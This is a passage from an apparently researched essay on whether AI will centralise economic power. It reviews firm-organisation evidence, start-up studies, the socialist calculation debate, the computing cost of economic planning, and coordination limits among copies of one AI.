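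The model is also about motivating people, but an intent-aligned AI manager would learn the neighbourhood's tastes because its owner wanted it to, whether or not it had a fallback. In an economy run entirely by such AIs, the model's reasoning would apply only to the separate human owners. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that some decisions would stay local even then, because signals take time to travel and nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, so a local AI may need the right to act on its own. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

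### Goldfarb's reply

The economist Avi Goldfarb, of the University of Toronto, responded to the chapter in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*. He accepts that AI might centralise power in organisations but gives three reasons why it might do the opposite.

The main objection is that headquarters has know-how too. In a franchise, the people who understand marketing and supply chains often work at headquarters, while local staff follow a manual. If AI makes know-how transferable, it can move from headquarters to local owners as well as the other way. A restaurant owner with a capable AI could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large chain does, and might no longer need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that AI could decentralise decisions in this way, but expect centralisation to prevail where joint direction matters a lot.

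Goldfarb also expects AI to let individuals do what used to take a department. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it in an innovation challenge. He expects access to spread quickly, since 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024, and he points out that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason to expect otherwise.

In the model, Goldfarb's first two points mean that AI raises α, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's points mean that it raises K or makes λ matter. In the example with ten cafés, suppose K rises from 5 to 10 while α rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The bar still falls, from 2.49 to 1.61. Even if managers could do everything alone, so that α was 1, the bar would be 2.22, which is still below 2.49. But once headquarters can process every café, K cannot rise further, and any later improvement in what managers can do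 alone raises the bar again. So AI might favour headquarters first and managers later.

*From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) describes a case that supports both sides. The consultancy KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and connected it to KPMG's records of past software migrations, including 200,000 pages of internal documentation. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. Knowledge that had been scattered among projects became an asset that KPMG owns and competitors can't buy, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig would expect. A consultant who left could buy the same assistant but would lose the archive. But individual consultants now use that knowledge on the spot, as Goldfarb would expect.

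Goldfarb acknowledges that fast diffusion depends on competition among AI developers. In a 2026 policy brief, the OECD describes the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, as dynamic over the past three years, but sees lasting structural risks elsewhere in the AI industry. The trade publication PPC Land reports that France's competition authority concluded in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84% of the global market for AI agents. A restaurant owner who uses AI to leave a franchise could therefore still depend on one of these three companies.

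### What earlier computers did to shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence is mostly about information technology that predates generative AI, and their best examples are retailers. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs Fields built a system at headquarters that told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said its co-founder, Debbi Fields. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock.

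Independent shops have also lost market share. Single-shop businesses accounted for about half of American retail sales and employment in 1977 and about a third in 2007. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. The four largest retailers had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and now have over 40%. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

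Other research links this trend to computers. Firms that invest more in information technology grow larger, and large investments in software predict later gains in market share. But the trends have other possible causes, such as cheaper transport and weaker enforcement of competition law. Two well-known chains are also a hand-picked sample. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research that attributes most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 to chains opening in more places. This expansion can raise the largest chains' national share without leaving any town with fewer shops to choose from.

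Walmart also shared its live sales data with its suppliers, which remained separate companies. So the same system that took decisions away from store managers made it easier to work with other firms.

### Which decisions move up and which move down?

In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2013), Bloom, Garicano and colleagues measured who makes decisions, which the retail figures don't. They illustrate their theory with two examples. A century ago, an ambassador could decide matters of war and peace because asking the government at home took too long, but faster communication ended that. Over the same period, easier access to medical information has let nurses diagnose complaints that used to require a doctor.

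In their theory, workers handle common problems and pass the rare ones up to a manager. A firm can either teach workers to solve more problems or have them ask more often. Technology that makes knowledge easier to acquire favours teaching, which moves decisions down to workers, while technology that makes asking easier moves decisions up to managers.

Bloom and colleagues tested this on manufacturing plants in the United States and Europe. They surveyed plants about how much say plant managers had over investment, hiring, new products and marketing, and how much say workers had over their tasks and pace, then matched the answers with data on software. They found that:

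- Plant managers had more autonomy where the firm used enterprise resource planning, software that brings data on orders, stocks and machine failures into one system.
- Production workers had more autonomy where the plant used computer-assisted design and manufacturing.
- Both had less autonomy where the firm had an intranet.

Plants that already trust their managers might buy different software. To deal with this, Bloom and colleagues used two factors that plants don't control. One was distance from Walldorf, the German town where the first major vendor of planning software started. Plants nearer the town were more likely to adopt the software. The other was the cost of telecommunications, which differs between countries because of regulation. Both made the results stronger, although distance from Walldorf might also reflect other differences between regions.

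Planning software gives headquarters a view of the whole firm, as Walmart's system did, but it came with more autonomy for plant managers. AI can both give expert advice to a worker on the spot, which raises α in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's terms, and let headquarters read reports from everywhere, which raises K. The theory therefore predicts that generative AI will move some decisions up and others down, depending on how a firm uses it.

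### Do large firms gain more from AI?

Larger firms are adopting AI sooner. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) finds from a US Census Bureau survey, run from November 2025 to January 2026, that 18% of firms used AI in at least one part of the business, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used it. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that the top 5% of American public companies by revenue are 9.8 percentage points more likely than the rest to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for companies. But large firms that adopt it use it less per employee.

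*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that non-technology companies with the deepest use of AI have about 20% more staff than those with minimal use, while companies in between have 2% to 6% fewer. It also found signs that highly valued firms are more likely to adopt AI, so size may have led companies to adopt AI, rather than AI making them grow.

The strongest evidence that AI makes large firms larger predates ChatGPT. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, measured firms' investment in AI from their employees' résumés. Firms that invested more grew faster, the growth was concentrated among larger firms, and industries with more AI investment became more concentrated. Firms had to build this AI themselves, with specialists and data that small firms lacked, whereas anyone can rent generative AI by the month.

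The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) found no significant link between adopting non-generative AI and rising market power. For generative AI, it found openings for smaller firms but also advantages for already capable firms. Mark-ups grew faster at firms that patent AI, especially in the information and communication sector, so companies that develop AI may be gaining more market power than companies that use it.

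### Start-ups are more numerous and smaller

Generative AI seems to be helping people start firms. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed 94,789 American start-ups that began between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT. They used the jobs each start-up's staff did to estimate how much of its work was exposed to AI, meaning that AI could affect it. Within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, start-ups with more exposed work had begun to cut staff. A start-up whose work was entirely exposed would have cut staff by 8%. The average start-up was 31% exposed, which implies a cut of about 2.5%. Meanwhile, new start-ups created enough jobs to offset these losses almost exactly.

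*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) measured exposure from how people actually use Anthropic's Claude. It found a larger rise in new firms and a much larger fall in their size. Employment in new firms still rose by 7%, and the new firms were less likely to cluster in the usual venture capital centres.

In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared start-ups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. The AI start-ups had about 15% lower shares of both managers and entry-level workers, and their hierarchies were flatter by half a level of seniority. According to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, their valuations were at least as high.

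| | Number of start-ups | Staff per start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 6% more in more exposed markets | 4% fewer |
| Bena and colleagues | 20% more in highly exposed industries | 25% fewer among new entrants |
| Kim and Koning | Not measured | 25% fewer among start-ups backed by the accelerator Y Combinator, 12% fewer in a broader sample |

These results fit Goldfarb's prediction better than Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's, at least for new firms. But the OECD found that large companies often buy AI start-ups, so more start-ups now may not mean more independent firms in ten years.

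Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted a billion-dollar company with one employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite this as a sign of centralisation, but Goldfarb observes that it could equally be radical decentralisation. Which it is depends on how many such companies there are. Decisions within a one-person firm are fully centralised, but a million of these firms competing with each other would make an extremely decentralised economy. If one of them produced everything, it would be the single controller that proponents of the centralisation argument have in mind. Headcount is therefore a poor guide to power. The growth that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report at firms that spend heavily on information technology was mainly in sales, not staff.

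### Fewer managers, but who decides?

Large companies are cutting managers too. Quartz, using data from the research company Revelio Labs, reports that American job postings for middle managers were about 42% lower in late 2025 than at their peak in April 2022. The end of a hiring boom probably explains part of the fall.

Having fewer managers could centralise decisions or spread them. Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, describes the company's plan in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, written with Roelof Botha, an adviser at the investment firm Sequoia. They say that middle managers exist mainly to carry information up and down, and that AI can do this instead by keeping a constantly updated model of the whole company. Staff would consult this model and make their own decisions, and some would have full authority over a problem for a set period, such as 90 days. Block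 would centralise information but leave ethical and high-stakes decisions to people. The plan is at an early stage. Munis (2026) reported in Fortune that Dorsey had cut Block's staff by 40% a few weeks before the essay, so the essay also serves to justify the cuts.

Cutting managers quickly may be a mistake. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) models a firm in which junior workers pass difficult problems to experts. As AI improves, each expert at first supervises fewer workers, partly because AI lets less skilled people do the junior jobs, and they pass up more problems. Later, when AI also solves many of the hard problems, each expert supervises more workers than before. A firm that removes its managers in the early phase would have too few people to handle the difficult problems.

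### From one firm to a whole economy

These recent studies counted staff, managers, sales and new companies, but none measured who makes which decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list testing whether AI adoption shifts authority within firms as a direction for future research. Bloom and colleagues ran a test of that kind, but on software from before generative AI.

Even good measurements of firms would not show how AI is changing the economy as a whole. The start-up studies compare industries or markets that are more exposed to AI with those that are less exposed. If founders who would have opened restaurants opened software companies instead, the gap would widen without a single extra firm. If AI helped every industry equally, there would be no gap. Measures of concentration within an industry have a similar limit. The four largest retailers could double their share of retail sales without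 owning a mine or power plant, but the argument for a single controller depends on one organisation spanning all of these industries.

Estimates of AI use also depend on how use is defined. Castellacci reports that 7% of American firms say they use AI to produce goods or services, while 17% say they use it in at least one business function. Babina (2026) warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that different datasets on AI capture different things and can lead to different conclusions.

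The largest gap in this evidence is that the firms studied are unlike the ones in the argument. In Bonney and colleagues' survey, 66% of firms that used AI used it to support their workers, and only 2% had reduced employment because of it. The evidence therefore describes companies staffed by people who have local knowledge and need a reason to work hard. A robotic industry would have AI managers that can copy what they know to each other. Evidence about café managers who guard their knowledge is little help in judging whether a thousand owners of such robots would produce less than a single owner.

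## Can a central AI know enough to plan an economy?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café managers know things that headquarters can't learn, which is a small case of Hayek's knowledge problem. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether anyone could plan a whole economy from one place. The argument was at first about socialism, and capable AI has revived it.

### The socialist calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the debate by arguing that socialist planners could not work out the cheapest way to do anything complicated. One of his examples was a railway. A private company choosing between a tunnel through a mountain and a longer line around it can look up the prices of steel, land and labour and compare the totals. A state that owns all the steel and land never buys them, so they have no market prices, and planners can't tell which route uses up more valuable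 resources. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) recounts that Mises accepted that an isolated farmer could choose between grazing and hunting without prices, because the farmer can see what each brings in. In a modern economy, he thought, each material has too many possible uses for one mind to survey.

Supporters of planning could point to a result from 1908, when Enrico Barone wrote down the equations for an economy in which supply meets demand everywhere. The equations took the same form for a planned economy as for a competitive market, but Barone doubted that anyone could solve them in practice. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way round this. A planning board would set prices, raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything left over, and so find the right prices by trial and error. Lange later decided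 that computers had made even this unnecessary. According to *Revisiting the Computation Problem* (Cwik and Engelhardt, 2023), he declared that an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a minute.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no single mind ever has all the facts that go into the equations, and that this is a greater difficulty than solving them. Suppose, in his best-known example, that a new use for tin appears or a tin mine closes. People who use tin don't need to know which happened. They see the price rise, so they use less tin or switch to a substitute. That raises the substitute's price, and its users cut back too. Thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though hardly any know what caused the shortage.

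Economists still disagree about who won the debate. Cottrell and Cockshott, who defend planning, describe two histories of it. In the version leading economists told after the Second World War, Lange won because he showed that planners could in principle match a competitive market. In the version Don Lavoie and others told in the 1980s, the two sides were discussing different problems. Lange explained how to reach a balance when products and methods stay the same, whereas Mises and Hayek were concerned with an economy that keeps changing. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024) observe in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* that Hayek's and Mises's followers still proclaim victory.

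Faster computers help only if the difficulty lies in solving a planner's equations. AI might also help to write the equations, which requires gathering scattered facts, capturing skills that people can't put into words, finding out what people want and what they would give up to get it, and learning things that nobody knows until somebody tries them.

### Gathering scattered facts

Much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind was ordinary local information. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a farmer who knows that one field drains poorly in its southeast corner. A moisture sensor could record that too. Cottrell and Cockshott proposed in 1993 to collect such data with a cheap personal computer in every enterprise, a national Teletext system and universal product codes. Robots would make this easier still, because a robot that drills a hole can log the time,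 power use and drill bit wear at almost no extra cost.

The amount of detail required would still be a difficulty. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) that planners have to divide goods into categories so narrow that everything in a category is interchangeable. A winter coat in Smolensk is not the same good as a winter coat in Moscow, because somebody would have to transport it from one city to the other. If planners ignore location, they can produce enough coats in total and still leave one city without enough.

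Delay is the other difficulty. Hayek thought the economic problem was mainly to adapt quickly to change, and concluded that the people on the spot should decide. If a conveyor belt snaps in an automated mine, the robots beside it should reroute the ore before a distant data centre revises the national plan. A central AI could let local copies of itself do this on their own, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect. The mine and the data centre could still have the same owner, so Hayek's argument from speed counts against centralised decisions but not much against concentrated ownership.

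### Capturing tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge as "we can know more than we can tell". In an example from the Cosmos Institute, a local business owner asks a bank manager for more time to repay a loan, and the manager senses that something is wrong. The manager is responding to the owner's posture, the rhythm of his speech and differences from earlier meetings, but could not list these cues. A planner might train a model on recordings of many such meetings. The institute replies that somebody has to choose what to record, and that the model inherits this person's judgement of what matters.

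Polanyi also thought that nobody could teach driving from theory, but some cars now drive themselves. The institute concedes this but argues that driving mostly requires seeing and moving, while lending requires understanding people.

Tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle to planning a robotic industry, because an operator can copy a robot's skill without putting it into words. Even if nobody can explain how a robot welds an awkward joint, its trained model will work in other welding robots.

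The AI company Thinking Machines sides with Hayek. In *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (July 2026), it argues that central planning fails because productive knowledge is tacit, local and fleeting, not because planners lack intelligence. Chefs and shopkeepers keep renewing what they know as they work, so a central copy soon goes out of date. The company cites Toyota, which in 2014 brought expert craftsmen back onto its automated lines to build up the knowledge needed to teach the machines. It makes exceptions for chess and mathematics, where AI can advance quickly on its own because the goal is fixed and easy to state and no relevant facts are hidden.

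Thinking Machines sells tools that let organisations train models on their own knowledge, so it has a commercial reason to hold this view. Its reasoning may still be right for shops and restaurants, where the knowledge is about customers' changing tastes. A steel mill is somewhere between a restaurant and chess. Like chess, it has a goal that is easy to state, but ore varies and furnaces wear in ways nobody can fully see. A central AI would have to keep learning from each mill, and it could do this through copies of itself working there.

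### Getting people to reveal wants and costs

People may have reasons to misstate facts they know. A factory manager who expects next year's quota to depend on this year's capacity will understate capacity, and a hospital competing for supplies will overstate its needs. Shalizi, writing about *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planning, says there is no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to planners.

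Dai's loyal copies would solve the problem of factory managers who lie, but customers, landowners and foreign suppliers would still have reasons to mislead the planner. Some people would also hide what they know to protect themselves. Luke Drago, who writes about how AI could make governments and companies care less about people, expects people to resist planners' attempts to monitor them, and thinks the difficulty of capturing hidden knowledge will help them.

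It is harder for a planner to learn what people want than what industry can produce. The Cosmos Institute quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that AI can embody the preferences and knowledge of many or even all humans. An AI that has read a person's messages and purchases could guess much of what they would like. But a purchase is informative partly because the buyer gives up something else to make it. If everything were free, the planner would learn very little from a request for a larger flat.

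Even Cottrell and Cockshott, who favour planning, therefore keep a market for consumer goods in their planned economy, so that planners can learn what people want from what they buy. Workers receive certificates for the hours they have worked and spend them in shops. The planners adjust each price until the goods just sell out, then compare it with the labour that went into the good. If a shirt that took two hours of labour sells for three, they make more shirts, and if it sells for one, they make fewer.

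Mises's original concern was costs. Lambert and Fegley (2023), in *Economic Calculation in Light of Advances in Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*, restate his view that capital accounting needs the money prices that arise when people exchange privately owned means of production. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich provided a partial substitute for these prices. The best plan for reaching a given goal yields a "shadow price" for each resource, which is how much closer to the goal one more unit would bring the planner. If an extra tonne of copper would allow two more motors, and the planner values each motor at 5, the shadow price of copper is 10. Planners can use shadow prices to compare the tunnel with the longer line.

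But someone first has to decide that a motor is worth 5. Shalizi observes that a planner needs such a weight for every good, at every place and time, and that no human could supply more than a tiny part of them except by guesswork or an arbitrary rule. A dictator couldn't either, and has to leave the details to staff who don't know the dictator's preferences. An AI could fill in millions of weights, but whether those weights would reflect what anybody wants depends on whom it asks and whether those people have a reason to answer truthfully.

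### Discovering what nobody knows yet

Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 over the objections of the rest of the company. Sony's market research had consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. The Cosmos Institute uses this case to argue that some economic facts do not exist until somebody acts. Few people wanted a Walkman before there was one, so a perfect record of existing preferences would not have helped.

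Phelan and Wenzel (2023), in *Big Data, Quantum Computing, and the Economic Calculation Debate*, similarly conclude that removing all limits on the volume, speed and variety of planners' data would not solve the problem of economic calculation, because the market does more than add up dispersed information. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, likewise hold that computation cannot replace discovery through competition.

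AI could make it easier to discover which products work and which ones people want. It could design a thousand products, simulate how each would perform and have robots make small batches of the most promising ones. Simulation works better for engineering than for taste, because new products can change people's habits, as the Walkman did, while the laws of physics stay the same. To find out whether people want a product, the planner would still have to sell some.

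A single organisation can run such trials. Sony was one company, and Morita got the Walkman launched because he was senior enough to overrule his colleagues. But if Sony had refused, a rival could have launched a similar player, which would be impossible under a single planner. The advantage of separate owners is this second chance, which matters most for products that a sensible central committee would reject.

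### How much computing does a plan take?

Suppose that a planner has somehow collected all the facts. The basic planning equation is

x = Ax + d

Here d lists how much of each good should reach its final users, x lists how much of each to make in total, and A lists how much of each good is needed to make one unit of each other good. Ax is what industry uses up in making x.

With two goods, the equation is easy to solve. Suppose that each unit of power takes 0.2 units of steel to produce, each unit of steel takes 0.5 units of power, and the planner wants 80 units of steel and 50 of power left over. Then

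steel = 0.2 × power + 80

power = 0.5 × steel + 50

Substituting the second line into the first gives steel = 0.1 × steel + 90, so steel and power are both 100 units. Industry uses up 20 units of the steel and 50 of the power.

Another method is to guess and correct. The planner starts with the final demands alone, works out the inputs they require, adds those, and repeats.

| Round | Steel | Power |
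|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 50 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 98 | 95 |
| 3 | 99 | 99 |
| 4 | 99.8 | 99.5 |

The choice of method hardly matters for two goods but makes a very large difference for millions. Cottrell and Cockshott estimated how long a mid-1980s supercomputer would take to solve the equations for ten million products, roughly the number in the Soviet economy.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
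| Direct elimination, as in school algebra | about 1.5 million years |
| Guess and correct, 20 rounds | about 3 years |
| Guess and correct, skipping inputs that a product doesn't use | about 17 minutes |

The last method is so much faster because each product uses only a small fraction of the economy's goods as direct inputs. Cottrell and Cockshott assume an average of about 100, so nearly all of the ten million entries in a product's row of A are zero. Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* also presents a method for balancing a plan in which the work grows as N log N, where N measures the complexity of the economy. Doubling the number of goods would then slightly more than double the work.

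Shalizi accepts that such calculations are feasible but denies that they are the hard part. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, his 2012 reply to supporters of Cockshott, he points out that the equations assume a fixed list of goods and a single way to make each one. But steel, for example, can be made with more electricity or with more coal. The better process depends on what else the electricity could be used for, which depends on every other choice in the plan. Finding the best combination is a linear programming problem, the kind Kantorovich studied.

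Shalizi says that with the best general methods, the work of computing a plan grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of quantities to choose. In 2012, good commercial software on a desktop computer could solve a problem with 12 million quantities in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. The economist Alec Nove also put the number of distinct Soviet products in 1983 at 12 million. But a plan has to say where each good should be, and allowing for just a thousand places gives 12 billion quantities. That thousandfold increase multiplies the work by about 30 billion, so the computer would need 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years, for one plan.

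It is unclear how much of this obstacle better hardware has removed. Frontier, the supercomputer that Cwik and Engelhardt used as their benchmark in 2023, performs about a billion billion operations a second, perhaps ten million times as many as a 2012 desktop. In theory, that would cut the thousand years to under an hour, or to about a week without Shalizi's generous assumption. But a supercomputer gets its speed from thousands of processors working side by side, and Shalizi argues that linear programs split up well among processors only if they have a special structure. He sees no reason why an economy's linear program should have that structure.

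Cwik and Engelhardt get a far longer time for a different problem. They calculate that Frontier would need 108,529 years to distribute 373 million goods, the number on sale at Amazon, among 8.2 billion consumers and businesses. In a day, it could solve the problem for 59,272 goods. The time is so long because they assume that, for every consumer, each good may affect the value of every other, as a baseball makes a bat more useful. But most pairs of goods are unrelated. If each good affected only 100 others, the same arithmetic would give about eleven days. Planners who sold consumer goods through shops, as Cottrell and Cockshott propose, wouldn't need to solve this problem.

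Economies of scale are a more serious obstacle, and the case for one giant industry depends on them. Linear programming assumes that the thousandth unit takes the same resources as the first. But a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and most of its fuel whether it carries one passenger or a hundred, and a steel mill also has large fixed costs. Shalizi notes that no general method efficiently solves planning problems with economies of scale. The same savings that would make one producer better than many therefore make its best plan harder to compute. Economies of scale also cause problems for markets, because they lead to monopolies.

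However, the planner only needs a plan that beats what separate owners would achieve, not the best possible one. It could also divide the problem by giving each region or industry its own computer and letting the computers trade. Shalizi remarks that each computer would then be very like a firm. A single owner could run this system using internal prices, so the computing problem, like the problem of delay, is mainly a reason to spread out decisions rather than ownership.

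### A simulation in which the planner won

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) reports a computer experiment that compared a central planner with a market in simulated economies of 150 sectors. The planner received a noisy estimate of demand and solved x = Ax + d to set each sector's output. In the market version, 140 firms adjusted their output over ten rounds as prices responded to shortages. The experiment scored both on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, poor quality, corruption and violations of people's rights.

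The planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.31 for the market. It outperformed the market in all of the first ten economies and in five more that Fernández Salguero had set aside, and a search for shocks that would reverse the result found none. The ranking was the same in another hundred economies. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left 8% of essential demand unmet, compared with 78% for the market.

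Fernández Salguero warns that these results don't show planning is better in practice, because several features of the program favoured the planner:

- Firms picked their sectors at random, and in a typical economy 40.7% of sectors had no firm at all. No firm could enter an empty sector, however high the price rose.
- The program fixed the planner's violations of rights at zero, so it could not lose points for them whatever it did.
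- The planner knew exactly which inputs every sector needed. The firms did not, though they also didn't have to buy any inputs.
- The planner had a rule that favoured essential sectors, and unmet essential demand was one of the things the scoring penalised. The market had no equivalent, such as emergency reserves.
- The scoring compared the planner's total output with what final users wanted. In the steel example above, it would credit the planner with 100 units of steel when only 80 would be left over.

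A later version could fix most of these, and the market's score would probably improve a great deal if firms could enter empty sectors. Hayek's objection would still be untested, because the planner's estimate of demand was off by only about 3% and the program gave the planner much of the local information that Hayek thought no planner could collect.

The same paper tested whether people would lie to the planner. In a simulation, 1,500 participants could exaggerate their needs by 15% to 140%. Audits caught 91% of the exaggerations, and liars ended up worse off on average. But the auditor already had a fairly good estimate of each person's true need, and nobody could falsify it. Penalties work well under those conditions, but a real planner would have difficulty getting such an estimate.

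The experiment does support Cottrell and Cockshott on computing. Solving the equations for 2,600 sectors took less than a hundredth of a second. Fernández Salguero concludes that data, incentives, conflicting goals and control of the system are bigger obstacles than the size of the calculation.

### What failed in the Soviet Union and Chile

Soviet planners lacked the data and computers that this argument assumes. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) describes how they balanced supplies against needs largely by hand. One researcher complained of spending 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% on modelling. The first Soviet model of the links between industries, built in 1960, grouped products into 157 categories. If the economy had 12 million products, the average category contained more than 70,000, so a plan could balance on paper while factories waited for a particular ball bearing.

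In 1962 the Soviet computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network for planning the economy. The Cosmos Institute puts its cost at more than a trillion dollars in today's money, and says the authorities refused to fund it because they doubted it would recover its cost. The Soviet Union therefore never tested computerised planning of the whole economy.

Better computers would not have solved all the planners' problems. Factory managers had reasons to hide capacity, and a target in tonnes rewards a mill for rolling thick plate even when its customers need thin sheet. According to Shalizi, the planners settled disputed choices by internal bargaining and favouritism. AI and robots would remove much of the hand calculation and many of the dishonest reports. But leaders would still choose the targets, and an AI aligned to them would maximise tonnes of steel if that was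 what they wanted.

Chile's Project Cybersyn, which began in 1971 under President Salvador Allende, had more modest aims. State-owned factories sent in figures by telex, and a statistical program looked for unusual changes. People then decided what to do, and only selected problems went up to a higher level. Fernández Salguero, drawing on Eden Medina's history of the project, describes it as a feedback system with human decision-makers, not an attempt to calculate the best plan for the country. The project ran into political, organisational and material limits, and the military coup of September 1973 ended it before it could show whether it improved production. It is therefore poor evidence for or against the claim that computers can plan an economy. A central AI might work in a similar way, monitoring everything but stepping in only when local units need help.

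### Is it easier to plan steel, power and weapons?

Most of the debate assumes that planners want to satisfy consumers. But in the argument for centralised power, whoever controls the robotic industry may mainly want more mines, power plants, robots and weapons. The controller would then choose d, the final demand in the equation x = Ax + d, and wouldn't need to find out what millions of people want.

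In his reply to critics, Shalizi accepts that planning works when planners have good data, an unambiguous goal and a problem of limited scope, and that computing power keeps widening this scope. A controller of heavy industry comes closer to those conditions than a government trying to clothe and feed a population. It would also need far less computing if it could plan 60,000 kinds of goods instead of 12 million, about a hundred million times less by Shalizi's formula. But the list can't shrink indefinitely, because tanks and power plants need bearings, wiring, lubricants and machine tools, which need inputs of their own.

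War economies offer some support for central planning. During the Second World War, the United States government allocated steel, copper and aluminium among military and civilian programmes under its Controlled Materials Plan. The Soviet Union built more tanks than Germany in 1942, after losing much of its industrial territory. Both governments could move resources quickly because they knew what they wanted. But the American plan covered only those three metals. Private firms ran most of the factories and dealt with thousands of subcontractors, so the government didn't need to know how they made each part. The United States built more aircraft than any other country this way, which suggests that separate owners can also produce a great deal when the goal is clear.

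Peacetime planning lacks that clarity. After the First World War, the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath proposed using wartime methods to plan the peacetime economy in physical quantities, without money. Mises and Hayek rejected the idea, and Cottrell and Cockshott agree with them that it was highly problematic.

Soviet heavy industry shows what a planner can achieve by pursuing a few goods for decades. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was making more steel than the United States, though its economy was much smaller. But its planners struggled to turn that steel into as much useful output as the Americans got from theirs. A ruler who cares only about military strength can ignore poor shoes and empty shops, but steel wasted on badly designed machines could have gone into weapons. Mises's question about the cheapest way to do something therefore applies to arms as well as railways, although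 planners with a fixed goal can use shadow prices to answer much of it.

Discovery is harder to plan than production, even in the military. A state can decide how many drones it wants, but it can't know in advance which designs will still work once an enemy has adapted to them. Rival states do some of the testing that competing firms do in a market, but mistakes do much more harm. Tests between the state's own robots would help, provided the AI tried designs that should fail according to its current best theory.

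The knowledge problem is a much weaker objection to a single AI that runs mines and arms factories than to one that tries to please consumers. This frees the controller of one handicap but gives it no advantage over separate owners of robots, who would have the same sensors, copyable skills and ability to calculate, and would each have fewer goods to plan.

A planner that can ignore what people want is also more dangerous. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) doubts that AI could do all the data collection and computing that markets do, but argues that central control would be worrying even if it could. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He writes that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible from the region.

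Acemoglu also questions whether markets will keep knowledge dispersed. When he wrote, Google and Microsoft were leading the development of AI, and he could easily imagine much of humanity getting its information from a single model. That would centralise information even if no planner intended it. Acemoglu thinks regulation may now be necessary to preserve the decentralisation that Hayek valued, although Hayek's admirers usually oppose regulation because it interferes with prices.

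## What would still go wrong inside one very large AI organisation?

A single AI running mines and arms factories would largely avoid the knowledge problem, but it would still have to make thousands or millions of copies work together. Even if Wei Dai is right that every copy would want exactly what the owner wants, which nobody has yet shown, the copies could still lose contact, overlook something important or all make the same mistake. In the comments on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai suggested calling such losses "coordination costs that are unrelated to value differences".

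A hundred separate robot firms would also have many of these problems. The problems count against a single controller only if they grow with the size of the organisation or arise because its parts are all the same.

### Delay and broken links

A signal in optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 km and back. A robot arm moving at two metres a second covers 20 cm in that time, so a distant data centre can't steer it around a person who steps in its way. On a battlefield, each side jams the other's radio, so the link may be lost completely. Between Earth and Mars, a signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes each way, and roughly every two years engineers stop sending commands for about two weeks while the Sun is between the two planets.

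As with the snapped conveyor belt, the remedy is to let a copy on the spot decide. Copies of one AI should be better at this than people because each can work out what the others would do in its place, but only if they have the same facts. Suppose two copies each run a depot with a spare pump, and a power plant between the depots reports a broken pump just before all the links fail. If the rule is that the nearer depot sends its pump, both copies know what to do without exchanging a message. But if the copy at the nearer depot then finds a crack in its pump, the other copy can't know, and the plant gets nothing. They could avoid this by always sending both pumps, but that would waste a trip nearly every time. Separate firms would face the same choice, so the delay comes from distance and not specifically from central control.

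### How much can one copy take in?

A language model can only work with a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) sets out the resulting limit on a team. If N agents each send a report of m tokens (short chunks of text) to a coordinator whose window holds W tokens, the coordinator can read all the reports only if

N × m ≤ W

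Beyond that point, adding agents can dilute the useful information.

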